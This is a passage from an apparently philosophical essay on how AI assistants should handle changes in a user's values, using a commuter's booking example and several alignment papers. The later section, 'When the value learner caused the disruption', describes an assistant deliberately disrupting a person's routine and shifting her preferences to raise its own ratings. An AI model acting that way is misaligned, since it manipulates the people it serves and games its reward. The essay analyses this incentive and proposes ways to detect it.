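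A defender could reply that the system should protect only what the person explicitly asked it to protect, and only for as long as she said. The commuter never asked anyone to keep her tolerant of crowds, so under this rule the assistant should book X.

Pettigrew's weighted average offers a compromise. If the commuter's earlier self gets a share a of the weight and her present self gets the rest, the average w is 8 − 3a, and the assistant should book X unless a is above two-thirds. The arithmetic resembles the earlier calculation with p. However, more evidence about her would move p towards 0 or 1, while no amount of evidence would show how much authority her earlier self deserves.

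Kanwal and Tran (2026) take a third position in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, so designers should govern how those preferences develop as well as satisfy them. The person should endorse a change in values on reflection, and the change should rest on good information and not result from manipulation. They also distinguish instrumental goals from deeper values, so on their account, learning about the bus would change only the commuter's goals.

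The commuter's new dislike of crowds would probably justify revising the model of her terminal values, because the strike wasn't an attempt to manipulate her and she is right about how crowded the train is. The assistant would still have to ask whether she endorses the change, since she might prefer to get over it.

A person asked whether she endorses a change in her values will answer with her new values. Bob, once converted, will endorse his conversion, so his endorsement is no evidence that it was legitimate. Kanwal and Tran can reply that the other two conditions don't depend on what he now wants, and that his conversion fails at least one of them if the theories are false. They point out that medicine already makes such judgements, since the rules on informed consent distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. This is a good reply for clear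 cases, but in less clear ones, whoever decides what counts as good information can dismiss any change they dislike.

The most workable policy may combine the three. The assistant would follow the person's present values by default, keep to specific instructions she gave in advance, and look into the history of a change only when there is some sign of deception or pressure. For the commuter, all three parts lead to X. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that preferences change too much to be the target for a general assistant, and that designers should instead align the assistant with an agreed ideal of what a good assistant does. A good human assistant who noticed that his employer had started avoiding crowds would probably mention it before changing all her bookings. But people would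 still have to agree on what a good assistant should do about Alice.

### When the value learner caused the disruption

Nobody planned the strike to change the commuter, but a value learner might plan a disruption because an observer can learn more about someone when her options change. Suppose the assistant books her on the bus for a week to see how she reacts, and her w rises to 8 by the end. Her w could rise by the same amount if the assistant broke down for a week.

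Carroll and colleagues count both as influence. By their definition, a policy influences a person if, even as a side effect, her reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy optimal under it influences her.

Even an ordinary commute can create this incentive. If the assistant made crowds bother her less, lowering w from 5 to 2, her rating of her usual train would rise from −50 to −38. A system scored on her ratings at the time of each trip would gain 12 points per trip, even though no train had become faster or emptier. Counting this as a gain assumes that utilities from before and after a change in values can be added on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues note is contested.

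One of their eight objectives scores each step by the values the person would have had without the system. Suppose w had an 80 percent chance of staying at 5 without the assistant and a 20 percent chance of rising to 8 anyway. The average is 5.6, so under this objective the assistant should book Y. But the assistant has caused her to mind crowds at the rate of 8, so Y would leave her worse off by 4.

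It seems better for the assistant to use her current values when it books her trips, and for designers to use her original values, the ones she would otherwise have had, when they judge whether it should have disrupted her routine. By her original values, with w at 5.6, each later booking of X instead of Y loses 0.8, so the assistant gains nothing by causing the change. This would not stop every kind of unwanted influence because, as with Derek, a person's original values can favour an outcome that will change them.

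It also requires knowing what she would have been like if the assistant had left her alone, which nobody can observe directly. To run such a test, designers could ask for people's consent, leave a randomly chosen group's bookings as they were, and offer both groups the same choice between guaranteed trips, once before the disruption and once after. If w rises only in the group whose routine the assistant disrupted, the assistant is the likely cause.
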